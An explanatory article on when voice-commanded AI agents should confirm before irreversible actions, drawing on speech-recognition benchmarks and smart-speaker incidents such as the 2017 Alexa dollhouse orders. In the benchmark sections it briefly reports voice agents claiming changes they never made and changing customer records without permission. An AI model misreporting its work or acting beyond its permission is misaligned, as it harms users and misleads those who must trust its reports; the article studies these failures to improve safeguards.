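# When voice-commanded AI agents should confirm before taking irreversible actions

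## What is a confirmation protocol, and why does a spoken command need one?

A voice agent is an AI system that carries out spoken instructions through software or devices. It may order goods, send messages, move money or unlock a door. A confirmation protocol is the set of rules for when the agent acts at once, when it repeats the instruction back or asks a question first, and when it declines. Pilots and air traffic controllers have long had rules of this kind, and so have nurses who take orders from doctors by telephone.

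Confirmation rules are meant to prevent errors such as a misdirected parcel. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses this error as its running example, and *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) works through a version with a second voice in the room. A user asks an agent to send a parcel to fifteen Oak Street, and a bystander says "fifty" just as the user says the number. The agent's speech recogniser outputs "fifty", which is a plausible house number. A language model then plans a sensible action, a delivery order, and writes it as a tool call, which is a structured command with its arguments filled in, here the address 50 Oak Street. The delivery service accepts the command and the parcel goes to the wrong house.

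No component failed, but as Latif and colleagues point out, nothing in the sequence checked whether the evidence was good enough for an action that costs money and is hard to undo. If the agent had asked "fifteen or fifty?", the user would have answered in a moment and the parcel would have arrived.

The agent could order the same wrong parcel for other reasons. If the bystander speaks after the user instead of over them, the agent may hear both numbers correctly but take "fifty" as the user's correction of "fifteen". Ivry and colleagues cite experiments in which voice assistants made this mistake. Even with no bystander, the user might say "fifty, sorry, fifteen" and the agent might place the order before the correction arrives. Better speech recognition would help with overlapping words, but it would do little to stop an agent from obeying the wrong person or acting too soon.

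### From sound to action

Developers build voice agents in two main ways. In a cascade, or chained pipeline, a recogniser turns the audio into text, a language model decides what to do, and a synthesiser speaks the reply. In a speech-to-speech design, a single model takes in the audio, chooses the tool call and speaks the reply.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Voice Agents*, that a cascade leaves a written record between its stages, which makes errors easier to locate. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, recommends the cascade to developers who want to store the transcript or run policy checks before the language model responds. But the text omits tone of voice and overlapping speech. The transcript of the parcel order reads "send a package to fifty Oak Street", with nothing to suggest that two people were talking. A single model keeps those cues and could in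 principle use them, though Latif and colleagues find that current models rely mostly on the words. A single model's path from sound to decision is also much harder to inspect.

An on-screen transcript may not match what a voice agent acts on. In a cascade, the application can display the text that the language model received, but with a single model the transcript usually comes from a separate recogniser running alongside. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives the example of a caller whose words the recogniser rendered as "I had otoo accident", while the agent replied, correctly, about an auto accident. The reverse could also happen, with "fifteen" on the screen and "fifty" in the tool call. OpenAI also warns developers that the transcript may arrive after the agent's response has begun. A useful check therefore takes its values from the tool call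 the agent is about to send, since those values determine what the agent does.

Such a check belongs at what Xu and colleagues call the commitment boundary, the point at which an interpretation the agent could still revise becomes a stored fact, a plan or a command ready to run. The boundary doesn't always fall at the end of speech. A user can stop talking before giving the agent enough to act on, and an agent can start preparing an order while the user is still speaking.

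Some recent designs put the confirmation check in software outside the model. In GPT-Live, OpenAI's system for conversations in which both sides can talk at once, a voice model handles the talking and passes reasoning and tool use to a second system. OpenAI leaves permissions and confirmations to the developer's application, which checks them before it runs its tools. The conversation can continue while a command waits. A separate check seems right for anything expensive, because a rule in a model's instructions works only when the model follows it.

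### What a typist sees and a speaker does not

Someone who types an order has a built-in chance to check it, because the screen shows the characters the machine will receive. A typist who meant 15 and typed 50 can catch the mistake before pressing Enter. Pressing Enter also marks the message as finished and as meant for the machine. By contrast, most of the sound that reaches a microphone, as Latif and colleagues note, is meant for somebody else or for nobody.

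A speaker who said "fifteen" has only their memory of saying it, and that memory is accurate. If the machine recorded "fifty", the speaker can't know until it reads the number back or the parcel doesn't arrive.

In conversation, people routinely give each other evidence that they have understood, which linguists call grounding. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Conversation and its Structure*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, compare it to a lift button that lights up to acknowledge a press. They also describe Clark and Schaefer's 1989 scale of the ways a hearer can show understanding. At the weak end, the hearer keeps paying attention, moves on to the next relevant remark, or says "uh-huh". At the strong end, the hearer paraphrases what the speaker said or repeats it word for word.

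In the parcel example, only the stronger forms of confirmation are useful. An agent that replies "OK, done" has acknowledged the order, but it would have given the same reply for either address. A paraphrase or repetition states the number, so the user can check it.

### What the agent can do, from least friction to most

1. It can simply act. A user says "turn on the lights" and they come on, which is the example of a request without any challenge in Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for makers of smart-home devices.
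2. It can act and offer an undo. After an order through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, a customer who has second thoughts can say "Cancel my order", according to Amazon's *Place Orders with Alexa*. (Alexa also prompts the customer before it buys.)
3. It can confirm implicitly, by stating what it understood while carrying on. A traveller asks to go to Shanghai and the system replies, "When do you want to travel to Shanghai?" The example comes from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*.
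4. It can ask a clarifying question about the uncertain part only: "fifteen or fifty?"
5. It can read the whole instruction back and wait for a yes. When a user asks to pay off a balance, OpenAI recommends that the agent name the card on file and the amount, $248.16 in its example, and ask whether to proceed.
6. It can demand proof through a second channel. Alexa sends customers to the Amazon app or website to complete some orders.
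7. It can refuse. One Pixel Watch owner reported on Google's user forum, in *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, that the Gemini assistant declined to open a garage door by voice and pointed to the Google Home app.

Protection does not rise evenly with effort along this list. A clarifying question is quick because it covers only the doubtful word, but if the recogniser mishears a number as "fifty" with high confidence, the agent will not ask. A full read-back still exposes the error if the user listens, but users must sit through it even when nothing is wrong. An implicit confirmation, such as "Sending that to fifty Oak Street", protects the user only if the agent leaves time for an objection before it places the order.

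Designers of older dialogue systems chose among these responses mainly by the recogniser's confidence. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three cut-off points. Below the lowest, the system says that it did not understand. Above it, the system confirms explicitly, then implicitly as confidence grows, and at very high confidence it does not confirm at all. This spares users many explicit confirmations, which are slow and awkward. But because the scheme uses only confidence, it would treat a request for a song and a request for a bank transfer alike, and it would accept a clearly spoken command from the television without confirmation.

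The list leaves out silence because silence is the right response when there is no request. Voice agents tend to answer whatever they pick up, so OpenAI suggests giving the model a "wait" tool that does nothing, for use when the latest sound is hold music, a television or a side conversation. OpenAI sensibly adds that the agent should ask for clarification if someone is clearly talking to it but the words are unintelligible.

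### How hard the action is to undo

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would be much harder or more expensive than checking first. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and everyday commands range from easily undone to permanent.

Stopping the wrong song takes one more command, about as much effort as answering a confirmation prompt, so the agent has no reason to ask first. A user who notices a mistaken returnable order in time can quickly cancel it, but otherwise has to repack the parcel and wait for a refund. A mistaken message is worse, since deleting it does not make the recipient forget it. A door can be relocked in a second, but that does not remove a burglar who has already come in. Money transferred to the wrong person may come back only if that person or the bank cooperates. Once a patient has received a drug dose, the staff can only monitor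 the patient and treat what follows.

OpenAI's recommended defaults for tool calls become stricter roughly as the stakes rise. The agent should make a low-risk lookup as soon as the request is clear, draft or summarise a message before sending it, and confirm changes to an account. For purchases, cancellations and payments, it should confirm the amount, the target and the consequence. For irreversible or high-impact actions, it should confirm explicitly and, where appropriate, offer to escalate.

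As an exception to the pattern, OpenAI wants the agent to confirm an exact identifier, such as an order or account number, even before a lookup that changes no data. One wrong digit can bring up another customer's record, and the agent cannot take back private details once it has read them out to a stranger. The agent should read the number back digit by digit because errors can go unnoticed when a number is spoken as a whole.

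An undo command is also a weaker safeguard than designers may want to assume. Ivry and colleagues propose scoring a wrong order as a violation even if the agent later cancels it and sends the parcel to the right address. An agent that guesses a missing house number also fails, even if the guess is correct. This seems harsh for a parcel that can be returned, but about right for transferring money or unlocking a door, because the harm can be complete before anyone says "cancel".

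The worse a mistake would be, the surer the agent needs to be before it acts. Latif and colleagues turn this into a formula for when to ask for confirmation. Under their formula, the same evidence can be enough to read out the weather but not to place an order.

### Three conditions for a correct action

An agent can be sure of the words and still act wrongly. Latif and colleagues say an action is correct only if the speech was meant for the agent (addressedness), the speaker had the right to order the action (authorisation), and the agent recovered the words correctly. A television that says "order more milk" fails on addressedness, even if the audio is clear. A guest who says "unlock the door" may fail on authorisation, even when speaking clearly and directly to the agent. The parcel went to number fifty because the agent got the words wrong.

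Because all three must hold, moderate doubts add up. If the agent is 95% sure of each, and the three are independent given the audio, the chance that the action is right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. Latif and colleagues apply the same calculation to the parcel order with illustrative values: 0.9 that the user was addressing the agent, 0.85 that the voice belonged to the account holder, and only 0.55 for the house number that the bystander talked over. The product is about 0.42, so the agent asks "fifteen or fifty?" and places the order only after it has the answer.

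The three conditions probably aren't independent in a case like this, because a second voice can make both the number and the speaker's identity harder to recognize. Even without independence, the chance that all three hold can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. For the parcel, the chance that all three hold is at most 0.55, however confident the agent is about the other two conditions.

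The conditions call for different remedies. Asking about the house number establishes what the speaker said. For authorisation, a household can restrict who may buy, and Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off* describes an option that limits orders to recognised family members. Google suggests a PIN for security devices and advises against relying on a plain yes or no for them. Even a good voice match only identifies the speaker and does not show that this person may order this particular action. A read-back does not establish authorisation either, because the guest who asked the agent to unlock the front door will say yes when asked to confirm.

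## How often do voice agents mishear, and which errors change the action?

Researchers usually measure mishearing by word error rate, which is the number of words a recogniser substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number the speaker said. A recogniser that turns "send a package to fifteen Oak Street" into "send a package to fifty Oak Street" gets one word in seven wrong, a rate of 14%. Hearing "the package" instead of "a package" would give the same rate, but the package would still go to the right address.

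Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, measured how much automatic speech recognition (ASR) errors affect an agent's actions. They ran 594 spoken requests through three recognisers and had a language model turn each transcript into a tool call or decide to make no call. An action counted as correct only if the tool and its arguments matched the original request. The model got 82.3% of the actions right from correct transcripts and between 71.9% and 74.9% from the recognisers' transcripts.

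The recognisers' word error rates ranged from 6.3% to 8.1%, and the recogniser with the lowest rate also led to the most correct actions. So word error rate may be a reasonable way to choose a recogniser, but it doesn't show which commands will go wrong, and a voice agent has to decide whether to confirm each command.

The model got 105 of the 594 requests wrong even when it had the correct words, and 149 wrong with the best recogniser's transcripts, so perfect hearing would, on balance, have removed fewer than a third of the failures. This is another reason for a confirmation to state the values in the tool call, since a read-back of the transcript would sound right even when the model had planned the wrong action.

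### Which words change the action

To compare kinds of words fairly, Wang and colleagues took 210 of the requests and made several copies of each, with one edit per copy. In "Set the temperature to 22", for example, they could change "the" to "a" or "22" to "32". Both edits give the same word error rate, but only the second changes the temperature.

The net loss for each kind of word is the number of requests that the edit broke, minus the few it fixed, divided by 210. Editing a negation broke 58 requests and fixed 4, a net loss of 25.7 percentage points. The last column of the table shows the results for errors that the three recognisers actually made.

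| Kind of word | Correct actions lost after one edit (points) | Real transcripts with such an error that ended in a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 25.7 | 20 of 42 (48%) |
| Number, date or identifier | 21.9 | 35 of 104 (34%) |
| Name of a person, place or product | 17.1 | 37 of 128 (29%) |
| Word that selects the action | 12.4 | 23 of 87 (26%) |
| Other argument value | 9.5 | 29 of 159 (18%) |
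| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 | 19 of 201 (9%) |
| Other minor word | 1.4 | 17 of 236 (7%) |

The real transcripts often contained several errors, so a failure in the last column may be due to a different word, but the order is the same in both columns. Misheard negations did the most damage per error, but they were rare, and errors in names and numbers accompanied more failures in total. The most common errors were in words that hardly matter, such as "the" and "a", so an agent that asked about every doubtful word would often ask about those.

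Nearly half of the calls that the edits broke had the right form but a wrong value. Software can reject a call with a missing argument, but it has no basis for rejecting 50 Oak Street if that address exists. A read-back would have to state the action as well as the address to expose a lost "don't".

The exact percentages probably won't carry over to the best current agents. Wang and colleagues tested two small open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using only English requests in synthetic speech. They matched the edits by the number of words changed, not by how likely a recogniser is to make each mistake. The ranking was much the same for the second model, which lost 23.3 points for negations and 3.3 for function words. A stronger model might notice that an oven set to 22 degrees makes no sense, but it would have no such clue for a house number.

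Mishearing also reduces accuracy more when the request is complicated. *Audio2Tool* (Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues, 2026) gave the same open language models either the correct text of a command or a recogniser's transcript of it. With the transcript, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's exact matches fell from 84.1% to 80.3% on short commands such as "Open the trunk", and from 45.9% to 36.3% on commands in which speakers corrected themselves, such as "Set an alarm for 7... wait, make it 8". Even with the correct text, the model failed to produce an exact match for more than half of the self-corrected commands, so an agent has good reason to check a command that the speaker has just revised.

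### From single commands to whole calls

A single-command test gives the agent no chance to ask what the user meant. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whole conversations, using 278 customer-service tasks from retail, airlines and telecoms. A simulated caller asks for something like an exchange or a new flight, and the agent succeeds if the company's records end up correct and the caller gets the necessary information.

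OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks when given text instead of speech. Three voice models, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, completed between 31% and 51% with clean audio and American accents, and between 26% and 38% with more realistic audio. The realistic calls combined varied accents, background noise, a poor phone line and natural turn-taking (interruptions, coughs and remarks such as "hold on").

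On the retail tasks, Ray and colleagues also added these difficulties separately. Accents lowered scores by an average of 10 percentage points, turn-taking by 7 and noise by 4. The effects varied widely between models. Turn-taking lowered the score of OpenAI's model by 14 points, while xAI's model scored 4 points higher with it, though that increase may be due to chance.

An agent can fail a task without taking a wrong action, and the difference matters when actions are irreversible. Two annotators identified the first critical error in each of 91 failed calls. Some of the calls came from tasks that text models could do but most voice models could not, even with clean audio. The others came from tasks that most voice models could do with clean audio but not with realistic audio. The annotators attributed 29 failures to the agent's reasoning, 26 to transcription and 14 to the simulated caller.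 The rest included timeouts and cases where the agent made things up, such as claiming a change it had never made.

The most common obstacle was identifying the customer. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even after the caller had spelled them out. This frustrates the caller, but a failed lookup usually leaves the account unchanged. An error is more dangerous when the misheard value is still valid, such as a wrong amount or another customer's order number.

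#### Newer scores

The first τ-Voice results are out of date. Sierra, which developed the test, reports in its update *τ-voice* that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, a model that reasons before it replies, achieved the 67%.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis got a lower figure for the same model. Its results, reported in DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, were 52.1% for Grok, 39.8% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 and 37.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. The firm runs its own implementation of the test, according to its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*.

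Sierra's number is probably higher because the two testers set up the calls differently, not because its audio was easier. Sierra describes the latest rise as 29 points, which implies a previous best of 38%, the same as the top score with realistic audio in the original paper. If call setup can produce a 15-point gap, small differences between published scores shouldn't be taken too seriously.

Comparisons with newer models also need care. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* includes GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Realtime-2.1, but some of their results rest on only one or two trials. The Chinese edition, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, uses a revised test called τ-Voice 2.0, so its scores can't simply be added to the series of scores that runs from 30% to 67%.

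Training can also improve a voice agent's performance quickly. In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an open 30-billion-parameter model on the same tasks in speech and in text. The model used a wrong name, digit or identifier in 32% of the spoken runs and 2% of the text runs. They then trained it by trial and error, rewarding each successful tool call and completion of the task, and its τ-Voice score rose from 24% to 53%.

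The trained model recovered from 62% of mishearings, up from 42%. It had learned to ask callers to spell their names, although its training did not specifically reward this. Fan and colleagues also found that the share of tasks in which the agent changed records without permission fell from 23% to 10%. This is encouraging, but 10% is still far too high for an agent that handles payments.

#### Accuracy, speed and luck

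Accurate agents can be frustrating to talk to. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) tested 12 voice agents on 213 scenarios in airline service, healthcare staffing and IT support, five times each. To pass on accuracy, an agent had to leave the records in the right state, keep to the facts and the company's policy, and say key details correctly. To pass on experience, it had to reply at the right moment, keep its answers short and move the call along.

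No agent passed more than half of its calls on both accuracy and experience. The most accurate was a cascade built around GPT-5.4, which passed 50% on accuracy but less than 1% on experience, largely because of poor timing. GPT-Realtime-1.5, a speech-to-speech model, was more balanced, with 47% on accuracy and 57% on experience. The most accurate cascades took more than five seconds on average to reply when they had to use a tool, and adding a confirmation would lengthen their calls further.

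The results also varied a lot between attempts. The GPT-5.4 cascade passed on accuracy at least once in 81% of scenarios, but its estimated chance of passing all five attempts was 22%. One successful test of a payment command is therefore weak evidence that the command will keep working.

### Names, emails and codes

Word error rate is especially misleading for codes. As Bogavelli and colleagues point out, a transcript with one wrong character in a confirmation code scores almost perfectly, but the code is useless. Among their seven cascades, those that got fewer than 70% of key details right completed 37% of tasks, and the others completed 60%. The cascades also used different language models, which may explain part of this difference.

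*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tests the problem in its simplest form, in which an agent calls someone back to collect one missing item, such as an email address, and stores it. The simulated caller is unusually helpful, spelling accurately when asked and correcting a wrong read-back. A text agent completed all 200 core tasks.

The voice agents did much worse. Ray and Barres tested GPT-Realtime-2 at two reasoning settings, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 under three conditions: ordinary calls, noisy calls, and calls with interruptions and restarts. The agents stored the exact value under all three in only 14% to 41% of tasks. Pooled across the agents, the success rate depended heavily on what the caller had to give:

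- dates, 60%
- phone numbers, 47%
- personal names, 30%
- postal addresses, 10%
- email addresses, 8%
- invented names, 3%
- medicines, 2%

Dates and phone numbers have a fixed format, which limits what the agent can have heard. Medicine names come from a fixed list, but Ray and Barres did not give it to the agents. An agent that can match a payee against the user's contacts should therefore make fewer mistakes than one that has to transcribe a new email address, although it could still choose the wrong person if two contacts share a name.

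Errors also add up when an action needs several values. In a smaller experiment with a stricter prompt that told agents how to check each value, they stored each one correctly about three-quarters of the time. In calls that required three values, they got all three right only 53% of the time. A bank transfer can also require three values, a name, an account number and an amount, and one error is enough to make the transfer wrong.

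The agent can also misspeak. Bogavelli and colleagues found that spoken errors were concentrated in codes and other strings of letters and digits, and Ray and Barres estimated that 2% to 4% of agents' utterances contained a clear, potentially confusing defect. So a user may hear the right code while the tool call contains a wrong one, or reject a correct code because the agent mispronounced it. Showing long identifiers on a screen as well seems worthwhile.

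### Acting when the request calls for no action

Some errors are about whether to act at all. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) converted two written tests of tool use into synthetic speech. On the first test, which scored the tool call itself, three models scored 1.8 to 4.8 points lower with speech than with text. This drop is much smaller than in τ-Voice, probably because the models had to handle a single request rather than a long call.

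When speech did cause a failure, the most common reason was a wrong argument value, which accounted for 40% to 57% of such failures depending on the model. In another 26% to 37%, the model made the wrong decision about using a tool, and better transcription might not fix those failures.

For each of the 300 requests in the second test, the model had to choose between calling a tool, answering directly and asking for missing information. When no tool call was appropriate, GPT-Realtime-1.5 correctly held back in 73.1% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in 58.8% and the open model Qwen3-Omni in 43.9%. Qwen3-Omni therefore called a tool in more than half of the cases where it should not have, though it also called one in 92.7% of the cases where it should have.

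Laskar and colleagues don't break these errors down for the written version, so speech may not be the cause. The cause hardly matters when an action is irreversible. An agent that makes these errors will fill in a missing house number instead of asking for it, and a confidence score for the words won't reveal the mistake, because the agent heard every word correctly.

Vague requests lower accuracy even in writing. When Laskar and colleagues reworded the requests in the first test to be more ambiguous, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell by almost 25 points, several times what it lost by moving from text to speech.

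Agents also choose the right tool far more often than they get the whole call right. The survey *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) cites an open speech-to-speech model that scored 82.5% on tool selection but got only 33.0% of calls exactly right. A confirmation such as "I'll make that transfer for you" therefore covers only the choice of tool, which is the part the agent is most likely to have right.

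### Whose speech agents mishear

Accents can greatly reduce how often a voice agent succeeds, but the effect depends on the system. In the retail part of τ-Voice, varied accents reduced the success rate of xAI's model from 48% to 30% and that of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 from 71% to 60%. The rate for Google's model fell by only 1 percentage point.

EVA-Bench gives a different result for the same OpenAI model. Bogavelli and colleagues used one French-accented voice, and none of the three speech-to-speech models, including GPT-Realtime-1.5, lost a significant amount of accuracy. The cascades' task completion fell by 10 percentage points on average, and by 19 when the caller also had café noise in the background. One French-accented voice is weak evidence that speech-to-speech models cope well with accents, and the τ-Voice results count against that conclusion.

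Agents' performance also varied widely across the five synthetic callers in τ-Elicitation. On ordinary calls, the gap between an agent's best and worst caller was 27 points for GPT-Realtime-2 at its highest reasoning setting, 28 for Gemini and 15 for Grok. The best caller for one agent was not always the best for another. None of the agents checked more often with the caller it understood worst.

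All of these voices are synthetic, so the differences may partly reflect how a particular voice sounds rather than the accent it represents. Ray and Barres warn against treating their results as evidence about groups of people. Negi and colleagues found real speech in only 5 of 21 tests that examined what agents did as well as what they said.

There is even less evidence on callers with speech impairments. Ray and colleagues warn that voice agents may serve them badly, but report no separate results for them, and neither EVA-Bench nor τ-Elicitation tests impaired speech. A stammer or slurred speech could affect both the words the agent hears and when it decides the speaker has finished, so a threshold chosen for fluent synthetic callers may not protect these users.

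The same people may also have to answer more questions. An agent that asks for confirmation whenever its confidence is low will most often interrupt the callers it understands worst. If its confidence is high even when it mishears them, it will take the wrong action without asking.

### Can an agent tell when it has misheard?

An agent that uses its confidence to decide when to ask for confirmation needs that confidence to be calibrated, so that values it rates as 95% likely to be right are right about 95% of the time. If those values are right only 80% of the time, the agent will make four times as many errors as its designer planned for.

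Recognisers often attach a confidence score to each word, but the score doesn't measure whether the language model planned the right action. With a speech-to-speech model, the transcript is separate, so the score may not even reflect how the model interpreted the audio.

An agent's choice of when to check also indicates how well it recognizes that it may have misheard. In τ-Elicitation, Ray and Barres told agents to get each value exactly right and suggested spelling when unsure, but let the agents decide whether to check. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-Realtime-2 initially recorded the wrong value in 69% of cases. It checked 66% of its wrong values and 50% of its right ones.

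By these figures, about 75% of the values it checked were wrong, as were about 60% of those it didn't check. Checked values were somewhat more likely to be wrong, but unchecked values were wrong far too often to justify skipping a check. Gemini's results were similar. Grok checked almost everything, right or wrong, which is safer but means that its checks don't help locate the errors.

The agents checked more often when a value was hard or unfamiliar, such as a rare name. They were worse at noticing difficult audio, and only Grok checked more often in noisy calls. A rule based on the type of value, such as "always read back an email address", would avoid relying on the agent's judgement.

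Even when an agent checked a wrong value, it usually failed to fix it. The catch rate, the share of misunderstandings that a check reveals and corrects, was only 24% to 37%. Agents often repeated the error or replaced it with another wrong value, even though the caller was ready to correct them. When Ray and Barres told agents to ask for a spelling, read the value back, correct it and confirm it, success under all three conditions rose to between 37% and 54%, but calls took 21 to 28 seconds longer.

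It is also hard to predict which recognition errors will cause harm. Wang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to do this and measured how often it ranked a harmful error above a harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The model scored 0.62 using basic facts about the error, such as how many words had changed, and 0.78 using measures of meaning and the kind of word affected.

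That model could compare the faulty transcript with the correct one, which a live agent cannot do. Before using a confidence score, a developer should check it against what users meant, using recorded commands from the people who will use the agent. The developer should check names, amounts and different accents separately. Until then, a score of 95% is not a good enough reason for the agent to send money without asking the user to confirm.

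## Was the command meant for the agent at all?

In the best-known case of voice agents acting on speech meant for someone else, smart speakers reportedly ordered dollhouses, but the popular version of the story is partly wrong.

### The dollhouse orders of January 2017

In early January 2017, news outlets reported that a six-year-old in Dallas had ordered a $170 dollhouse and four pounds of sugar cookies through her family's new Echo Dot, a small Amazon speaker that runs Alexa. By most accounts she had asked it, "Can you play dollhouse with me and get me a dollhouse?" The technology site GeekWire published a photograph of the girl with both items and reported that the family planned to give the dollhouse to charity and was already eating the cookies.

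On 5 January the San Diego station CW6 covered the story on its morning show. Jim Patton, the presenter, said he loved the girl's words, "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse." Viewers then told the station that their own Echo devices had tried to order dollhouses.

There is very little evidence that any orders were completed, although this became a story about a wave of unwanted purchases. Patton doubted that any device had gone through with one, according to The Verge's *Amazon's Alexa started ordering people dollhouses after hearing its name on TV* (2017). He had seen one other email about it and had heard of a few more, along with some calls to the news desk. Amazon told GeekWire that to buy by voice, a customer had to ask Alexa to order a product and then answer "yes" when Alexa asked for confirmation.

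In February 2017, the fact-checking site Snopes tried to reproduce an accidental order using two Alexa devices. When the testers repeated the girl's sentence, Alexa began shuffling songs by the band Bauhaus. Only the word "order" seemed to start a purchase, and Alexa then gave the item and price and waited for a yes. It never bought anything by accident or combined two products in one order. Snopes also found no San Diego viewer who had received an unwanted dollhouse.

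Those tests can't settle what happened in January, because Amazon may have changed Alexa's software in the month before them. But the family's Alexa log also casts doubt on the popular version. A video of the log shows that Alexa replied to the girl's famous sentence by saying it couldn't find an answer. The order probably came from another exchange, in which Alexa heard a "yes" if Amazon's account is right. IBTimes UK's *TV news anchor accidentally gets viewers' Amazon Echo devices to order dollhouses* reports that the girl denied buying anything but admitted asking Alexa whether she could have cookies and a dollhouse. A six-year-old could easily say yes to the offer of a dollhouse without thinking of it as a purchase.

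In San Diego, the confirmation step seems to have stopped the orders because the broadcast didn't happen to include a "yes" at the right moment. The devices still woke up and treated a remark about an order as an order.

In Dallas, the confirmation step didn't prevent the purchase because the girl was in the room and could answer Alexa's questions, and her answer counted as much as a parent's. Hackett (2017) pointed out in *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy* that Echo devices came with voice purchasing switched on and did not distinguish between speakers. The girl meant her request for Alexa, so the failure was one of authorisation. Her parents later added a purchase code.

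Commands in broadcasts were more likely to take effect when they needed no confirmation. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation* describes how a 2016 radio story about the Echo reset a listener's thermostat by including a command to set the temperature to 70 degrees. A Burger King advertisement asked Google about the Whopper, and Google Home speakers replied with information from Wikipedia. Neither mistake did much harm.

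### A message that background talk confirmed

In May 2018, a couple in Portland, Oregon, got a phone call from one of the husband's employees in Seattle, who told them to unplug their Alexa devices. The employee had received a recording of them talking at home about hardwood floors.

Amazon's explanation, which Pullen (2018), in *Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her*, gives in full, describes four errors in a row:

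1. The Echo woke up because a word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa".
2. Alexa took the talk that followed as a request to send a message, and asked aloud, "To whom?"
3. Alexa matched more of the talk to a name in the customer's contacts, and asked aloud whether that name was right.
4. Alexa interpreted still more of the talk as "right".

This is a more serious failure than the dollhouse because Alexa did ask before acting. Its last question named the recipient and asked for explicit confirmation, as a careful designer would want. But the couple didn't know the device was listening, so they presumably never heard the questions. Alexa still picked up their voices and found answers in what they said.

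Amazon called the sequence unlikely, and it would be extremely unlikely if the four errors were independent. But they probably weren't, because all four came from the same conversation and the same microphone. Each question may also have made the next error more likely. After asking for a name, a system tries to match what it hears to a name, and after asking "right?", it tries to match it to a yes or a no. People often say "right" in conversation, and the system could take that as a yes.

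A spoken confirmation is therefore weaker against live conversation than against a broadcast. If background talk produced something that sounded like a yes one time in ten, the confirmation would let through a tenth of the overheard commands that reached it, however clearly the agent worded the question. Treating silence or an unclear reply as a no avoids some of these errors, but it wouldn't have helped the Portland couple, because Alexa mistook background talk for a clear answer.

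Amazon (2018) repeated this account in a letter to two US senators that July. It said that Alexa confirms important actions, such as sending a message, and that the company knew of fewer than ten complaints about Alexa mistaking a conversation for a request to send one. Customers were speaking to Alexa billions of times a month, so the error seems to have been very rare.

Complaints probably understate how often this happens, though. The Portland couple found out only because the recipient phoned them. If the recipient had ignored the strange recording, they wouldn't have known to complain. WHYY also mentions a North Carolina man who said his Echo had sent 20 seconds of his conversation to his insurance agent the year before.

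Amazon's letter gives a different example of an ordinary error: Alexa sets a kitchen timer for 13 minutes instead of 30. The customer normally hears the mistake in Alexa's reply and can repeat the request. That works because the customer has just spoken to Alexa and is waiting for a reply, unlike people whose conversation Alexa has overheard.

### How often smart speakers wake by mistake

A smart speaker is supposed to ignore everything until it hears its wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". A small recogniser on the device listens for the word. When it finds a match, the device starts sending audio to the company's servers, where a more powerful recogniser checks the word again.

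The first recogniser needs a threshold, much as an agent does when deciding whether to ask a question. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, took apart the software of a first-generation Echo and found that it scored possible wake words from 0 to 1. The device woke at scores above 0.57, or above 0.43 while it was playing music or in a call. A lower threshold makes the device easier to interrupt but also lets more wrong words wake it.

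To count the errors, Schönherr and colleagues put 11 smart speakers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker that played television shows, news and speech recordings. Light sensors on the devices registered when they woke up. The researchers replayed each suspicious moment ten times and discarded any that contained the wake word or a relative of it, such as "Alexander". Over 13 days' worth of English audio, they found the following numbers of false triggers:

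| Wake word | False triggers in 13 days of audio | About one every |
|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" or "Hey Cortana" | 198 | 1.6 hours |
| "Alexa" | 100 | 3 hours |
| "Computer" | 80 | 4 hours |
| "Amazon" | 67 | 5 hours |
| "Echo" | 43 | 7 hours |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 23 | 14 hours |
| "Hey Siri" | 9 | 35 hours |

Many of the triggers were phrases that sound like the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". A car horn in *The Simpsons* also triggered Alexa. The check on the company's servers rejected about half of the false triggers, though the share varied by wake word, and it rejected nearly all of Cortana's. When Amazon's servers rejected a trigger, the Echo stopped sending audio within a second or two.

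Dubois, Kolcun and Mandalari (2020) played 134 hours of television near popular smart speakers and in some cases saw 0.95 false activations per hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. For some devices, a tenth of the false activations lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to pick up something that sounds like a command.

These measurements are six years old, and manufacturers have had time to improve their recognisers. A speaker next to a television also picks up far more talk than one in a quiet kitchen. Most false activations do nothing, because the talk that follows doesn't resemble a request. The rates are useful mainly for showing that the first of the four Portland errors was common; the later ones were rare.

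Correctly detecting a wake word doesn't show that anyone is addressing the device. Even a perfect detector would have woken the Echos in San Diego, because Patton did say "Alexa". In the experiment by Schönherr and colleagues, people on news programmes said "Amazon" 62 times, 49 times about the company and 13 times about fires in the rainforest.

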